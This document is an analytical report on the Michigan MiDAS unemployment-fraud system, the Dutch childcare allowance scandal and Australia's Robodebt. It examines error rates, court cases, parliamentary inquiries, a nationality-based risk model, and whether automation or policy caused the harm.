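The figure most often quoted about MiDAS, a 93% error rate, comes from the agency's own review of part of the caseload. In December 2016 the agency announced that it had reviewed 22,427 fraud cases and overturned 93% of them (FOX 17, 2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of the reviewed cases were not fraudulent and that the system had flagged 53,633 cases in total. The agency had therefore reviewed fewer than half of the flagged cases at that point, although Carr and many others describe 93% as the error rate of the whole system.

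The Auditor General did not produce this figure. The Michigan Auditor General's *Archive 2016* lists audits of MiDAS, released in February, and of claimant services, released in April, both well before the agency announced its result. The February audit found that, on appeal, judges upheld 8% of the computer's fraud findings, reversed or dismissed 64% and sent 22% back to the agency, according to The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program*.

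Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) presented the 8% as a "92% error rate", which may be why the Auditor General is associated with 93%. But a case sent back for another look has not yet been found to be an error, and people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case. The agency also did badly in appeals that did not involve fraud. Judges sided with it in only 21% of them, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

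The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 fraud determinations that people had not appealed. The agency had made 40,195 of them by computer, and it reversed 85% of those. An investigator had been involved in the other 22,589, and the agency reversed 44% of those.

The two groups together had about 44,100 reversals, or 70% of all 62,784 findings. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) is therefore wrong to say that 85% of all findings were false. Northern Express repeats a lawyer's claim that the 85% comes from a 2015 Auditor General report, but it matches the agency's figure from August 2017.

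| Who reviewed the cases | Which cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judges, as reported by the Auditor General, February 2016 | Computer fraud findings that people appealed | 8% upheld |
| The agency, December 2016 | 22,427 cases from the first part of its review | 93% overturned |
| The agency, August 2017 | 40,195 cases decided by computer | 85% overturned |
| The agency, August 2017 | 22,589 cases with an investigator involved | 44% overturned |

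The reversal rate fell from 93% to 85% because the later review covered more of the computer's decisions. If all 22,427 of the early cases are among the 40,195, the agency must have reversed about 74% of the rest. The early cases were therefore unrepresentative of the rest, although a 74% reversal rate is still terrible for findings of fraud.

A reversal did not always mean that the person owed nothing. The agency says that in most reversed cases people had received too much benefit but had not intended to commit fraud. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency's own account of 14,454 cases in which staff had some involvement, casts some doubt on this. Averaged quarterly wages, which are poor evidence of an overpayment as well as of fraud, accounted for 72% of the reversals in those cases. The agency reversed these cases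 unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not. Some of these people may have been overpaid, but the agency could not show it.

The number of people accused is also uncertain. The agency gave a figure of about 40,000 in early 2017 and 49,910 that August. Either figure is a better guide than the number of cases, because some people had more than one case.

### Why rare fraud produces mostly false flags

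MiDAS was badly designed, but a much better system would also have accused many innocent people if the agency had treated its flags as findings of fraud. When fraud is rare, most flagged claims are honest, as with risk-scoring models. Suppose that 1% of 1,000,000 claims are fraudulent and that a detector correctly classifies 95% of the fraudulent claims and 95% of the honest ones. It flags 9,500 fraudulent claims and 49,500 honest ones, so 84% of its 59,000 flags are false.

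The detector would have to clear about 99% of honest claims for half of its flags to be right, and about 99.9% for nine in ten to be right.

Sending everyone a questionnaire and treating silence as guilt doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 60% of the people flagged don't answer, and honest and dishonest people are equally likely to ignore the letter. The agency then finds fraud in 35,400 cases, of which 29,700, still 84%, involve honest people. Silence is evidence of fraud only if dishonest people are more likely than honest ones to stay silent. When letters go to old addresses and unused accounts, silence mostly means that the person has moved or stopped claiming.

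MiDAS matched records for discrepancies and, unlike the detector in the example, did not estimate how likely fraud was. Nobody measured its accuracy in the way the example assumes, and the closeness of 84% to the agency's 85% is a coincidence. But the limit applies to any system that looks for something rare, even a far more capable one.

### The lawsuits against the state

*Zynda v. Arwood* was the first case to change the agency's practice. Several claimants, the United Auto Workers union and the Sugar Law Center, a legal group in Detroit, brought the federal suit and settled with the state in early 2017. The state agreed to halt collection from people with MiDAS fraud findings, as Hector reported in *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims*, and to review those findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in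 suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) adds that the agency would send fraud findings by post as well as email, tie wages to particular weeks and wait for the outcome of an appeal before collecting. Michigan also passed a law requiring a person to verify fraud findings.

Claimants seeking damages sued in the state courts. Grant Bauserman filed a class action in September 2015. The agency had claimed $19,910 from him, and he had appealed on time, but it took his tax refund before reviewing the information he had sent. It later declared its findings "null and void" and returned the money. Another claimant, Teddy Broe, had missed the agency's notices because they went to an online account he no longer used.

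The state argued that the claimants had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six-month time limit began when the agency first took a person's property, not when it issued the fraud finding. Bauserman and Broe had therefore filed in time, but a third claimant, Karl Williams, had not.

The state also argued that nobody could claim damages from it for this kind of constitutional violation. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). Reasoning that a right without a remedy is only a hope, the majority held that people can claim damages when the state violates their rights under the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution makes another branch of government responsible for enforcing the right or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Justice Viviano, dissenting, argued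 that courts may stop an unconstitutional practice but that only the legislature can create a right to damages.

The ruling did not establish that MiDAS had violated anyone's rights, because at that stage the judges had to assume the claimants' allegations were true. But it exposed the state to a trial over damages, and three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan reports that about 3,200 people joined the settlement, which works out to an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer said everyone would receive more than they had lost.

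### The claims against the vendors

The claimants in *Cahoo* also sued the companies behind MiDAS, which raised the question whether a supplier is responsible for building what its customer ordered. FAST and CSG argued that they were not responsible, because the agency controlled the policies and the logic trees.

In March 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, again in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, refused to dismiss the claims against them before trial. CSG had helped write the tender, which required software that could decide every type of issue without staff and make a decision when someone did not answer a questionnaire. CSG had also recommended averaging wages and urged the agency to make its staff less reluctant to find fraud.

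In CSG's favor, it had advised the agency to have an examiner review the system's recommended decisions. But under that plan, an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to depart from a recommendation, which made it easier to agree with the software than to disagree.

The case against FAST was weaker, and the judge acknowledged that it may have had little control over the agency's policies. But FAST had configured almost all of the system, had agreed to develop templates for its letters and had taken on some responsibility for legal compliance. FAST argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith and that no law then prohibited automatic decisions. The judge compared this argument to "just following orders" and replied that Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims.

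The decision meant that a jury could decide whether the companies were partly responsible. The claims against both companies were still pending in June 2023, when a federal appeals court ruled on other parts of the case in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

The appeals court also held that Moffet-Massey and Geskey were immune from the remaining claims. The four claimants left in the case had stopped receiving benefits before the agency accused them, and it took their money months or years later. *Goldberg v. Kelly* protects current welfare payments, but the judges found no precedent that clearly applied to recovering benefits already paid, after notice and a chance to appeal. They did not decide whether the notices were adequate. The lack of clear precedent mattered because many of MiDAS's findings concerned old claims.

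### Who was left without a remedy

The 2019 time limit excluded the most people from damages. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*, the class was limited to people from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015. By then MiDAS had been running for 17 months, so the limit excluded people such as Mendyk, who first lost money in May 2014. Michigan Public's *State Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure can seek damages* (2022) suggested that the case could cover as many as 40,000 people, more than 12 times the number who joined the settlement.

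People outside the class could still get refunds through the agency's review, which returned more than $20.8 million. But the refunds did not cover late fees or court charges, and Democrats in the state legislature said some families had lost their homes or gone bankrupt. The agency also had no working address for some of the people it owed money.

The *Cahoo* case could lead to damages only for the individual claimants, because the district court refused to let them sue on behalf of a class. When another woman, Suzette Heathcote, tried to join the case and revive the class claim, the court ruled that she had applied too late, and the appeals court agreed.

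Bankruptcy made matters worse for some people because the agency opposed cancelling debts it attributed to fraud. Mendyk and Cole both signed court settlements admitting fraud in their bankruptcy cases in spring 2017, only weeks after the state had agreed to review fraud findings like theirs. Mendyk, who maintained that she had misreported her wages by mistake, agreed to pay $6,793.70.

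## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: what the parliamentary inquiries found

The scandal concerns the childcare allowance, which Toeslagen ("allowances"), a department of the Dutch tax administration, awarded, paid and reclaimed. Officials made the decisions that ruined families. Software selected some of the files they checked, but the law, the courts and a political campaign against fraud largely determined what then happened to the parents.

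Two committees of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, investigated the scandal. The first questioned ministers and senior officials under oath in November 2020 about what they had known of the harsh treatment of parents. It published its findings a month later in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020). The second studied three decades of anti-fraud policy to explain why the scandal had been possible, and published its report as *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024).

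### Payment first, checks later

The government introduced the childcare allowance in 2005 to help parents combine work with raising children. The amount depends on income, and parents pay part of the childcare costs. About 583,000 households received the allowance in 2020, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens).

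Parents could apply for the benefit when they had just started using childcare or were about to. Toeslagen paid an advance within eight weeks, before checking the claim, and settled the final amount after the year ended. Parents therefore got help when the bills arrived, but mistakes often came to light only after parents had spent the money.

Some of the mistakes that led Toeslagen to reclaim the entire allowance were tiny. The second committee's list in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024) includes a wrong date of birth, a wrong hourly rate, a missing signature, a contract without the child's address and incomplete proof of payment.

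### The all-or-nothing rule

Under what became known as the all-or-nothing rule, a parent who fell slightly short of the conditions could lose the allowance for the whole year. In an example with invented figures, a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year. Toeslagen pays 90% of this, or €10,800, in monthly advances of €900, and the parents must pay the other €1,200. When Toeslagen checks the year, the parents can prove payments of only €11,400, because they paid the last €600 in cash without getting a receipt.

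A proportional calculation would give the family 90% of the costs they can prove:

0.90 × €11,400 = €10,260

They would then have to repay €540. Under the all-or-nothing rule they had no right to any allowance, so they owed the full €10,800, 20 times as much. If the same gap appeared in three successive years, the debt would be €32,400. Real debts could be much larger. *Speech Michiel van Nispen* (van Nispen, 2024) quotes Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, a mother whom the tax administration told to repay €125,000.

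Officials refused personal payment plans to parents whose debts they attributed to intent or gross negligence. In some periods they applied that label automatically to debts above a certain amount, so a missing receipt could lead to a large debt, and the size of that debt could make the parent look dishonest.

The first committee concluded that the law did not compel Toeslagen to be this strict, but that parliament had left few ways to soften the law. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises the government on bills, recommended a hardship clause so that Toeslagen could depart from the rules in unforeseen or distressing cases. The cabinet refused, arguing that Toeslagen had so many allowances to pay that it had to work like a machine, and that exceptions would clog it up. Members of parliament considered adding the clause themselves but did not do so.

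A separate division of the Council of State is the highest court for disputes about the allowance. In December 2012, in a dispute over parents' own contribution, it ruled that clients of De Appelbloesem, an agency that matched parents with childminders, had no right to the allowance. Officials could then defend the practice by pointing out that the court had upheld it. In August 2013 an official at the social affairs ministry, which was responsible for the policy, warned that full recovery was a harsh punishment for parents who had not known that anything was wrong, but the rule remained in place for another six years.

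The court abandoned the strict approach on 23 October 2019 by interpreting the existing law differently, which supports the committee's view that the law had always left room for a milder approach. Parliament had knowingly passed the law without a hardship clause, so the judges had some reason to think that it wanted strict enforcement. But courts also have to apply general principles of good administration, including proportionality, and the committee was especially critical of judges for finding reasons not to apply these principles until 2019.

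### Group fraud investigations

In April 2013 the television programme *Brandpunt* reported on a criminal group that had brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected allowances in their names. The report caused an outcry in parliament and the press. That year the tax administration set up a team called CAF to look for "facilitators", people or businesses that organised fraud by others. Many of its targets were childminding agencies.

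The investigations also hurt the agencies' clients. According to the Tweede Kamer's 2024 inquiry, the team's first weekly reports show that when an agency did not seem to have its affairs in order after a visit, Toeslagen immediately stopped the allowances of parents who used it. In September 2013 managers discussed stopping allowances en masse at suspect agencies and leaving parents to show that they were entitled to the money. This shifted the burden of proof to parents, even though there might be no evidence against them beyond their choice of childminding agency.

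Officials called this the 80/20 approach, after the presumption that about 80% of the parents in such a group were guilty and 20% were innocent. The case known as CAF 11, which the National Ombudsman examined in 2017, involved 232 families. Even if the presumption had been right, about 46 of them would have been innocent. The Ombudsman found that Toeslagen had been disproportionately harsh in stopping the families' allowances and recommended compensation. An advisory committee later concluded that Toeslagen had shown institutional bias in the case, and in 2020 further reports showed that the problems went well beyond this case.

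The reasons for suspecting an agency could be weak. In one project, health inspectors and tax officials together examined 88 childminding agencies and referred 14 of them to CAF. The project relied on a hunch that agencies with poor-quality care were also likely to have irregular finances. The investigators who first suggested this link had recommended researching it, but nobody did. Project leaders also could not tell the inquiry whether their risk profiles were based on evidence.

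Toeslagen also had a financial motive to pursue fraud. The second committee found that budget cuts had led agencies to justify enforcement with business cases in which the money they expected to reclaim would pay for more checks. This encouraged them to look for more fraud even where there was none.

### The fraud blacklist

From November 2013 to February 2020, the tax administration recorded suspicions in a database called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). It held data on at least 244,273 people, most of whom were entered by parts of the tax administration other than Toeslagen. Toeslagen had entered 9,084 people by the end of 2019.

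FSV was a register, not a risk-scoring model. Staff entered proven fraud, tips from neighbours, uninvestigated suspicions and ordinary requests for information, often without marking clearly which was which. They did not routinely check the suspicions or update the entries. About 4,500 employees had access until a clean-up in 2019, and some could see only that a person was in the database, not why. Employees could easily mistake an unverified tip for a finding, because the system had "fraud" in its name.

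People stayed in FSV for nearly five years on average. The tax administration did not tell them they were listed, even when they asked to see their data, so they could not correct a mistake or object. An entry could lead Toeslagen to check every application by hand, refuse a payment plan or withhold a final decision. At least 400 people waited more than a year for that decision. Toeslagen sometimes stopped an allowance on the day it made the entry, without investigating first.

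### The risk-scoring model

Toeslagen also used a risk-scoring model for the childcare and housing allowances. It originally hoped to spare parents a large bill later by finding likely errors before it paid an advance. The consultancy Deloitte proposed the approach on 12 April 2013, and Toeslagen decided to run a pilot. Four days after the *Brandpunt* broadcast, managers decided to speed up the pilot. Over the long weekend of 27 to 30 April, Toeslagen developed the model further, tested it and put it into use.

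Toeslagen did not write a functional design for the model or assess its privacy risks. Experienced staff suggested the indicators from their own work, and before the model went live nobody tested statistically whether these indicators predicted errors. According to a 2016 Deloitte presentation, Toeslagen was not retraining the model regularly and its staff did not properly understand the scores.

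The model learned from past applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect. Training produced a scorecard that assigned points to each of several dozen indicators. Every month the model used the scorecard to score each new or changed application from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to those that looked more like the incorrect examples. In principle, officials checked every application that scored above 0.8, plus the next highest if they had time.

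The indicators for the childcare allowance included income, whether the applicant was a single parent, the distance between home and childcare, and whether the applicant was Dutch. Another was how long the applicant had held a citizen service number, which Dutch authorities use to identify residents. People born in the Netherlands receive one around birth, so a number issued much later usually means the person immigrated. The model's scores could therefore reflect migration background even without information about nationality.

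An official checked each selected application against the law and often asked the parent for documents. The model did not decide whether anyone was entitled to the allowance. Toeslagen did not start paying on a new application until the check was complete. For a change to an existing allowance, it kept paying the old amount during the check.

The official could see the parent's file but not which indicators had produced the score. The official therefore did not know to check the distance if the model had selected an application because the childcare was implausibly far away, and could not tell if nationality had been the deciding factor. This human review could correct a wrong decision about one application, but it was a poor way to discover that the model was selecting the wrong people.

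### What happened to the people it selected

*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by Toeslagen (then called Dienst Toeslagen), examined how its officials had treated these applications. Between April 2013 and November 2019, the model selected almost 93,000 applications from more than 80,000 people. About 26,000 of these, roughly 325 a month, were for childcare. Officials reduced or stopped the allowance in 60% to 70% of cases.

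A reduced allowance does not prove that the application was wrong, so this rate may overstate how often officials found real errors. In a sample of 600 childcare cases, officials requested documents in 448 and did not get a full reply in 221. The law required them to send a reminder before stopping an allowance, but they sent one in only 71 of those 221 cases. In some procedures, they stopped the allowance in the same letter as the reminder. Parents challenged the outcome in 67 of the 600 cases and won 46 (69%). As with the MiDAS appeals, this percentage is not the error rate for all decisions.

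If Toeslagen fed such decisions back into the model as new training examples, the model would have learned partly to recognise parents whom officials treated harshly, such as those who did not answer letters. It is unclear whether this happened, because the Tweede Kamer's 2024 inquiry could obtain training data only for 2014 and 2019 and none of the model's results. The inquiry could not reconstruct how the model had worked.

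The agency's study also compared how harshly officials treated people selected by the model and people selected in other ways. For childcare, it compared the model group with 600 applicants whom Toeslagen had selected mainly because they received a large allowance. Officials treated the two groups similarly. Excluding a subgroup chosen because the government had already recognised them as victims, 146 of 500 people in the model group were recognised victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the other group.

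This is fairly good evidence that the harm came from the manual checks and the strict rules, and that selection by the model did not make them worse. It does not rule out that the model contributed to the harm, because the model determined who went through those checks. The study did not examine whether the selections or the decisions were correct. The agency's own staff reviewed the files, although two outside professors validated the design and results. The comparison group for the housing allowance was unsuitable, so the conclusion about that allowance is weaker.

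The groups did differ noticeably in how often officials marked a person after a check. The mark sent every later application or change by that person to an official as well. Officials applied it in 233 of the 600 childcare cases the model selected and 186 of the 600 others. It seldom led to new requests for documents, but it kept people under scrutiny.

The scores indicated that an application might contain an error, but Toeslagen also used them as a reason to suspect applicants of fraud. It added them to assessments by a team that screened suspicions of fraud and helped to start CAF investigations. The government told parliament in December 2021 that the model had played no part in such investigations and had to correct this statement in April 2022.

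### Nationality and discrimination

The data protection authority started its investigation after a tip in April 2017. The tax administration first told the authority that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of Toeslagen admitted that these statements had been incorrect or incomplete.

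The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens established that the model distinguished between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants from at least March 2016 to October 2018. The tax administration said the model had done so since 2013. Being non-Dutch raised an applicant's score but was not enough on its own to make it high. The model counted people with dual nationality as Dutch. Toeslagen removed the indicator when retraining showed it no longer helped predict errors.

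The authority found that the distinction by nationality had no objective justification and was discriminatory, because Toeslagen could have used a more relevant indicator that combined nationality with registration or a valid residence permit. Toeslagen's best argument for its indicator was that nationality can affect entitlement, since foreign parents qualify only if they live in the country lawfully. But many non-Dutch parents do, and the model did not take residence status into account.

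Officials also used nationality to search for fraud. In January 2014, Toeslagen requested data on everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently applied for an allowance, after a tip about false tax deductions by 120 to 150 people, linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. The search returned 6,047 people who had applied for the childcare allowance. Toeslagen's own analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse. The next month, Toeslagen retrieved data on all 363 Bulgarians who had applied for the childcare allowance in the previous seven months, after two citizen service numbers from an old fraud case became active again. It classed 246 people as risky.

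The authority ruled that these searches were discriminatory too, and that Toeslagen had unlawfully stored the second nationalities of Dutch applicants. It found too little evidence of racial discrimination, because it could not show that Toeslagen had intended to distinguish by race or ethnic origin or could have foreseen that effect. In 2021 it fined the finance minister €2.75 million. The junior minister responsible had already accepted the report's conclusions (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021).

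That same year Amnesty International went further, arguing in *Xenophobic Machines* that using nationality as a risk factor amounted to racial profiling. In 2022 the cabinet acknowledged that there had been institutional racism at the tax administration, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights reached the same conclusion. An analysis that year also found that the age of the citizen service number had a discriminatory effect, so removing nationality from the model in 2018 had not ended the discrimination.

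Figures that Toeslagen gave an advisory committee in 2019 show that its checks were unevenly distributed. The figures come from an older method that selected people with large allowances and other supposed risk factors. The second committee said this method reinforced the model's effects.

| Characteristic | Group ranked as highest risk | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 78.8% | 95.5% |
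| Family income below €20,000 | 82.3% | 7.3% |
| Single | 86.9% | 14.0% |
| At least 200 hours of childcare | 34.7% | 1.2% |
| Living in one of the four largest cities | 30.8% | 12.5% |

People without Dutch nationality made up 21.2% of the highest-risk group and 4.5% of the others. The government attributed part of this difference to low-income families receiving the largest allowances, but could not rule out bias. The explanation is plausible, especially for income, but it also means that Toeslagen concentrated its checks on the families least able to repay a year's allowance if the all-or-nothing rule was applied to them.

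Neither inquiry found that officials intended to harm people of a particular nationality. The first committee's remit excluded risk profiles based on nationality, and the second did not investigate officials' intentions.

### Whom the inquiries held responsible

van Dam (2020), in *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*, summed up the first committee's answer to its main question. Ministers and senior officials had had several chances since the allowance began to make different choices, and these could have prevented, reduced or repaired the harm to parents.

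The Tweede Kamer's 2020 inquiry concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It criticised the cabinet and parliament for passing a rigid law, the finance ministry for running the allowance as a mass process, and the social affairs ministry for neglecting its responsibility for the policy. It also held that the administrative courts had helped keep the harsh practice going for years and neglected their duty to protect individuals.

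Witnesses could attribute the government's delay in helping the parents to court rulings in the agency's favour, responsibilities split between ministries, and fears about cost, lawsuits and bad publicity. The committee accepted that these factors explained the delay but not that they justified it. It also found that ministers had repeatedly given parliament late, incomplete or incorrect information, partly because the ministries kept poor records.

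The committee had less than six months for its 2020 report and looked mainly at ministers and top officials between 2013 and 2019. Its remit excluded the blacklists and the conduct of junior officials, and did not formally include the role of the Tweede Kamer itself. The report is therefore strong evidence about who knew of the harm, but not about how much the software contributed to it.

The second committee covered most of these gaps and reached a broader verdict, holding all three branches of the state responsible. It found that the cabinet and parliament had failed, the agencies had acted unlawfully and the courts had not protected people. In its view, bad legislation had erased the difference between fraud and an honest mistake. It also found that members of parliament had approved poor laws, failed to fix them and pressed for tougher action against fraud.

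On risk-based checks more generally, the committee found that the authorities had violated the rights to privacy and equal treatment by ignoring existing legal safeguards. It warned that the underlying patterns remained and that a similar scandal could happen again, and it made recommendations to prevent one.

### Victims and compensation

The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Alongside its response to the first inquiry, Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021), the cabinet decided to pay victims a lump sum of €30,000 at short notice and to widen the existing compensation scheme. A separate organisation, the Uitvoeringsorganisatie Herstel Toeslagen, decides who counts as a victim.

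It has recognised tens of thousands of parents. About 5,500 of them were among the more than 80,000 people whom the risk-scoring model had selected. The larger figure covers both childcare and housing allowances, so the overlap understates how often selected parents with a childcare allowance were harmed. The overlap also does not show that the model caused the harm, since Toeslagen may have wronged the same parent in another year or through a group investigation.

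The Tweede Kamer's written answers from April 2024 describe the compensation process as going badly and causing a great deal of discontent and distrust. As of December 2024, the government had not decided whether to offer separate compensation to people the model had selected.

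## What the three failures share, and whether technology caused them

Software issued the demands for money in Australia and Michigan, but in the Netherlands officials issued them, and the risk-scoring model only picked some of the files they opened. The agencies in all three places still imposed debts or fraud labels they had not justified, and made many of the same mistakes.

### Eight failure patterns

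Eight patterns recur in the inquiries, audits and court rulings:

1. Unlawful rule: the agency decides many cases by a rule that departs from the law.
2. Weak data treated as proof: the agency has information that would justify asking a question, and treats it as the answer.
3. Reversed burden of proof: the claimant has to disprove a debt or fraud that the agency has not proved.
4. Officials removed or left without real power: before the decision takes effect, no official looks at the case who is also free to reach a different result.
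5. Recovery before review: the agency takes or withholds money before anyone has properly considered the person's side.
6. Savings or fraud targets: the agency commits itself to finding money or fraud before it knows how much there is to find.
7. Warnings and lost appeals that change nothing: staff, judges or outside bodies point out the fault, and the agency carries on.
8. Hidden logic: neither claimants nor the staff handling their cases can find out how the system reached its result.

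| Pattern | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful rule | Yes: debts from averaged income alone | Yes: automatic findings of fraud | Partly: the highest court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until 2019 |
| Weak data treated as proof | Yes: annual earnings totals | Yes: averaged wages and unanswered letters | Yes: use of a suspect childminding agency |
| Reversed burden of proof | Yes | Yes | Yes |
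| Officials removed or left without real power | Yes | Yes | Partly: officials decided by hand, under strict rules |
| Recovery before review | Yes | Yes | Yes: allowances stopped before any investigation |
| Savings or fraud targets | Yes: savings written into the budget | Partly: no known target, but penalties helped to fund the agency | Yes: expected recoveries were to pay for more checks |
| Warnings and lost appeals that change nothing | Yes | Partly: the director stopped automatic findings after 22 months | Yes |
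| Hidden logic | Partly: hidden from claimants | Partly: hidden from claimants | Yes: hidden from parents and officials |

Only three patterns fully fit all the cases: the agencies treated weak data as proof, reversed the burden of proof, and recovered money before review. An agency could do all three with paper files.

The Dutch case is the hardest to classify. Strict rules and unexplained selections limited the officials, but they had more freedom than Michigan's examiners and didn't always use it well. For instance, they often skipped the reminder that the law required, though no software or court ruling made them do that.

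Australia removed most officials from the process and restricted those who remained. In January 2017 a Centrelink worker told a journalist about errors in the system. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, published by Self Employed Australia, reproduces the royal commission's account, in which the worker said that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence the person or their employer had already provided. The department publicly dismissed the claims as incorrect, although it had introduced a manual check that tacitly confirmed some of them.

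Recovery was largely automatic too. A person still on benefits had 28 days to arrange repayment before the system began to withhold money. The department also used garnishee notices, which order a bank or the tax office to hand over a person's money. Software generated the vast majority of these notices.

The finer details of Robodebt's method were unclear even to Victoria Legal Aid's solicitors and an experienced barrister, according to Carney, so most claimants had little chance of understanding them.

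The patterns also reinforce one another. If claimants must disprove a debt, few reach a tribunal, so the agency receives few rulings against it and can treat each one as an exception. Carney reports that about one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached independent review by the tribunal, which would be roughly 400 of the 794,000. An agency that judged its accuracy by lost appeals would have concluded that few of its debts were wrong.

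### The dispute over causes

A Senate committee noted in a report reproduced by barnoldlaw (2022) that much of the early criticism of Robodebt concerned its automated processes and online system. Other writers think this focus places too little blame on the people in charge.

One of them is Paul Henman, a sociologist whose University of Queensland profile, *Professor Paul Henman*, lists degrees in computer science and social policy. His 2025 article, *Robodebt cultures and useful idiots: why Robodebt was not a techno-failure*, blames political and administrative culture. Carney places the article among work on an "overly responsive" public service, in which officials are too eager to give ministers what they want.

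There is a lot of evidence for this view. Officials left averaging out of the cabinet proposal and misled the Ombudsman, and technology caused neither. *Ignoring harm, saving face* (2025), a study of senior public servants, describes executives going to great lengths to avoid acknowledging or writing down what they knew about the scheme. Graycar and Masters (2021), in *A failure of artificial intelligence*, go further and call the process malign, meant directly or collaterally to harm and stigmatise recipients. That intent is harder to establish. Holmes, the royal commissioner, saw obliviousness or callous disregard towards people who could not cope with an online system, which is serious but falls short of intent to harm.

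Anton van den Hengel, who directs an AI research centre in Adelaide, made a similar argument when the commission reported. In the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *Robodebt needed more AI, not less* (2023), he said that Robodebt involved no AI, and that automation had magnified the impact of ordinary human decisions by applying them at scale.

The royal commission also blamed officials and ministers at length, but it concluded that the automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. This conflicts with Henman's title less than it seems to, because the commission was explaining the harm, and a decision made entirely by people can do far more harm once a machine carries it out.

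Carney (2026) thinks it is a stretch to call Robodebt automated decision-making, since it did little more than automate an existing data match and remove the human investigation that used to follow. He puts more weight on the government's power over people who depend on it, and on the speed and scale that automation adds to that power.

Priergaard's *Not my debt* (2025) traces Robodebt to the way Australia makes its budget. One department set welfare policy and another, the Department of Human Services, delivered the payments. When ministers demanded savings, the delivery department could not change entitlements, but it could run its services more cheaply or pursue more overpayments. It had been extending its compliance programmes for about 30 years. Automation promised to cut running costs and recover more overpayments at the same time.

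These explanations overlap, so citing one against another doesn't settle much. It is more useful to ask what would have happened if an agency had applied the same rule without the software, or used the software with a lawful rule.

### The same rule without the software

Robodebt's averaging rule produced bad debts whether an officer or a computer applied it. Before the online system, the department ran a pilot and a manual version in 2015, in which officers handled the cases. According to Holmes's account, reprinted in Tasmanian Times, this version also relied on tax office data to raise a debt when the person did not respond. The commission concluded that, if the pilot's results held at full scale, 60% of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate.

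Without automation, Robodebt would have raised far fewer debts. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* describes a plan to carry out as many reviews in a week as the department usually did in a year, which was 20,000. At a 60% failure rate, that many reviews would produce 12,000 bad debts every week instead of every year. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because an officer who only has to divide a total by 26 can get through more files than one who has to contact employers. But the projected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so a fully manual Robodebt of the planned size would probably never have been approved in the budget.

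Officers applying the rule might also have refused to continue, though the evidence for this is mixed. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* suggests that people who recognised the flaws accepted the system's output partly because they were uncomfortable with uncertainty. That may explain some of the behaviour of junior staff, but it is a weak explanation for the behaviour of senior officials who withheld legal advice about the problem from others.

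Michigan allows a rougher comparison. The agency later reversed 85% of its computer-made fraud findings and 44% of those with an investigator involved. It didn't assign cases at random, and investigators may have received the ones with better evidence, so the difference may not mean that people halved the error rate. The 44% is more informative by itself, because it amounts to nearly 10,000 reversed findings in cases where a person had taken part. Examiners had to follow the same logic trees as the software.

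The Dutch case provides the strongest evidence against blaming software. Officials stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents because of the childminding agency they used, which required no risk score. Among parents whose files officials checked, those selected by the model fared about as badly as those selected in another way. The Tweede Kamer's second inquiry also found that people on other social security benefits had been treated harshly for small mistakes. Without the model, officials would have checked different parents, but the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined them.

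### The same software with a lawful rule

AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) argues that the wrongs would never have occurred if the designers had built the system to uphold the law, with much more transparency and oversight. This is right about the averaged debts. A lawful version could have matched the records and sent the letters, but it could not have raised a debt without evidence of what the person earned in each fortnight.

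It would also have lost most of its appeal as a way to save money. If 60% of people did not respond, about 520,000 of the 866,857 planned reviews would have needed an officer to investigate. At 20,000 a year, that would have taken 26 years. The department could have hired more officers or, as before, reviewed only the most promising files, but either way it would have saved less than it had promised. The software could finish cases without staff only because of the unlawful rule.

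Even with a lawful rule, the system would still have sent letters to old addresses and counted some earnings twice because of bugs.

Carney's example of the "apportionment" errors shows that software can repeat a wrong rule across many cases even without a campaign against supposed cheats. Australia's benefits computers misapplied the law on how to divide earnings when a person's work fortnight overlapped two payment fortnights. The mistake caused at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments, which were individually small but built up over long periods.

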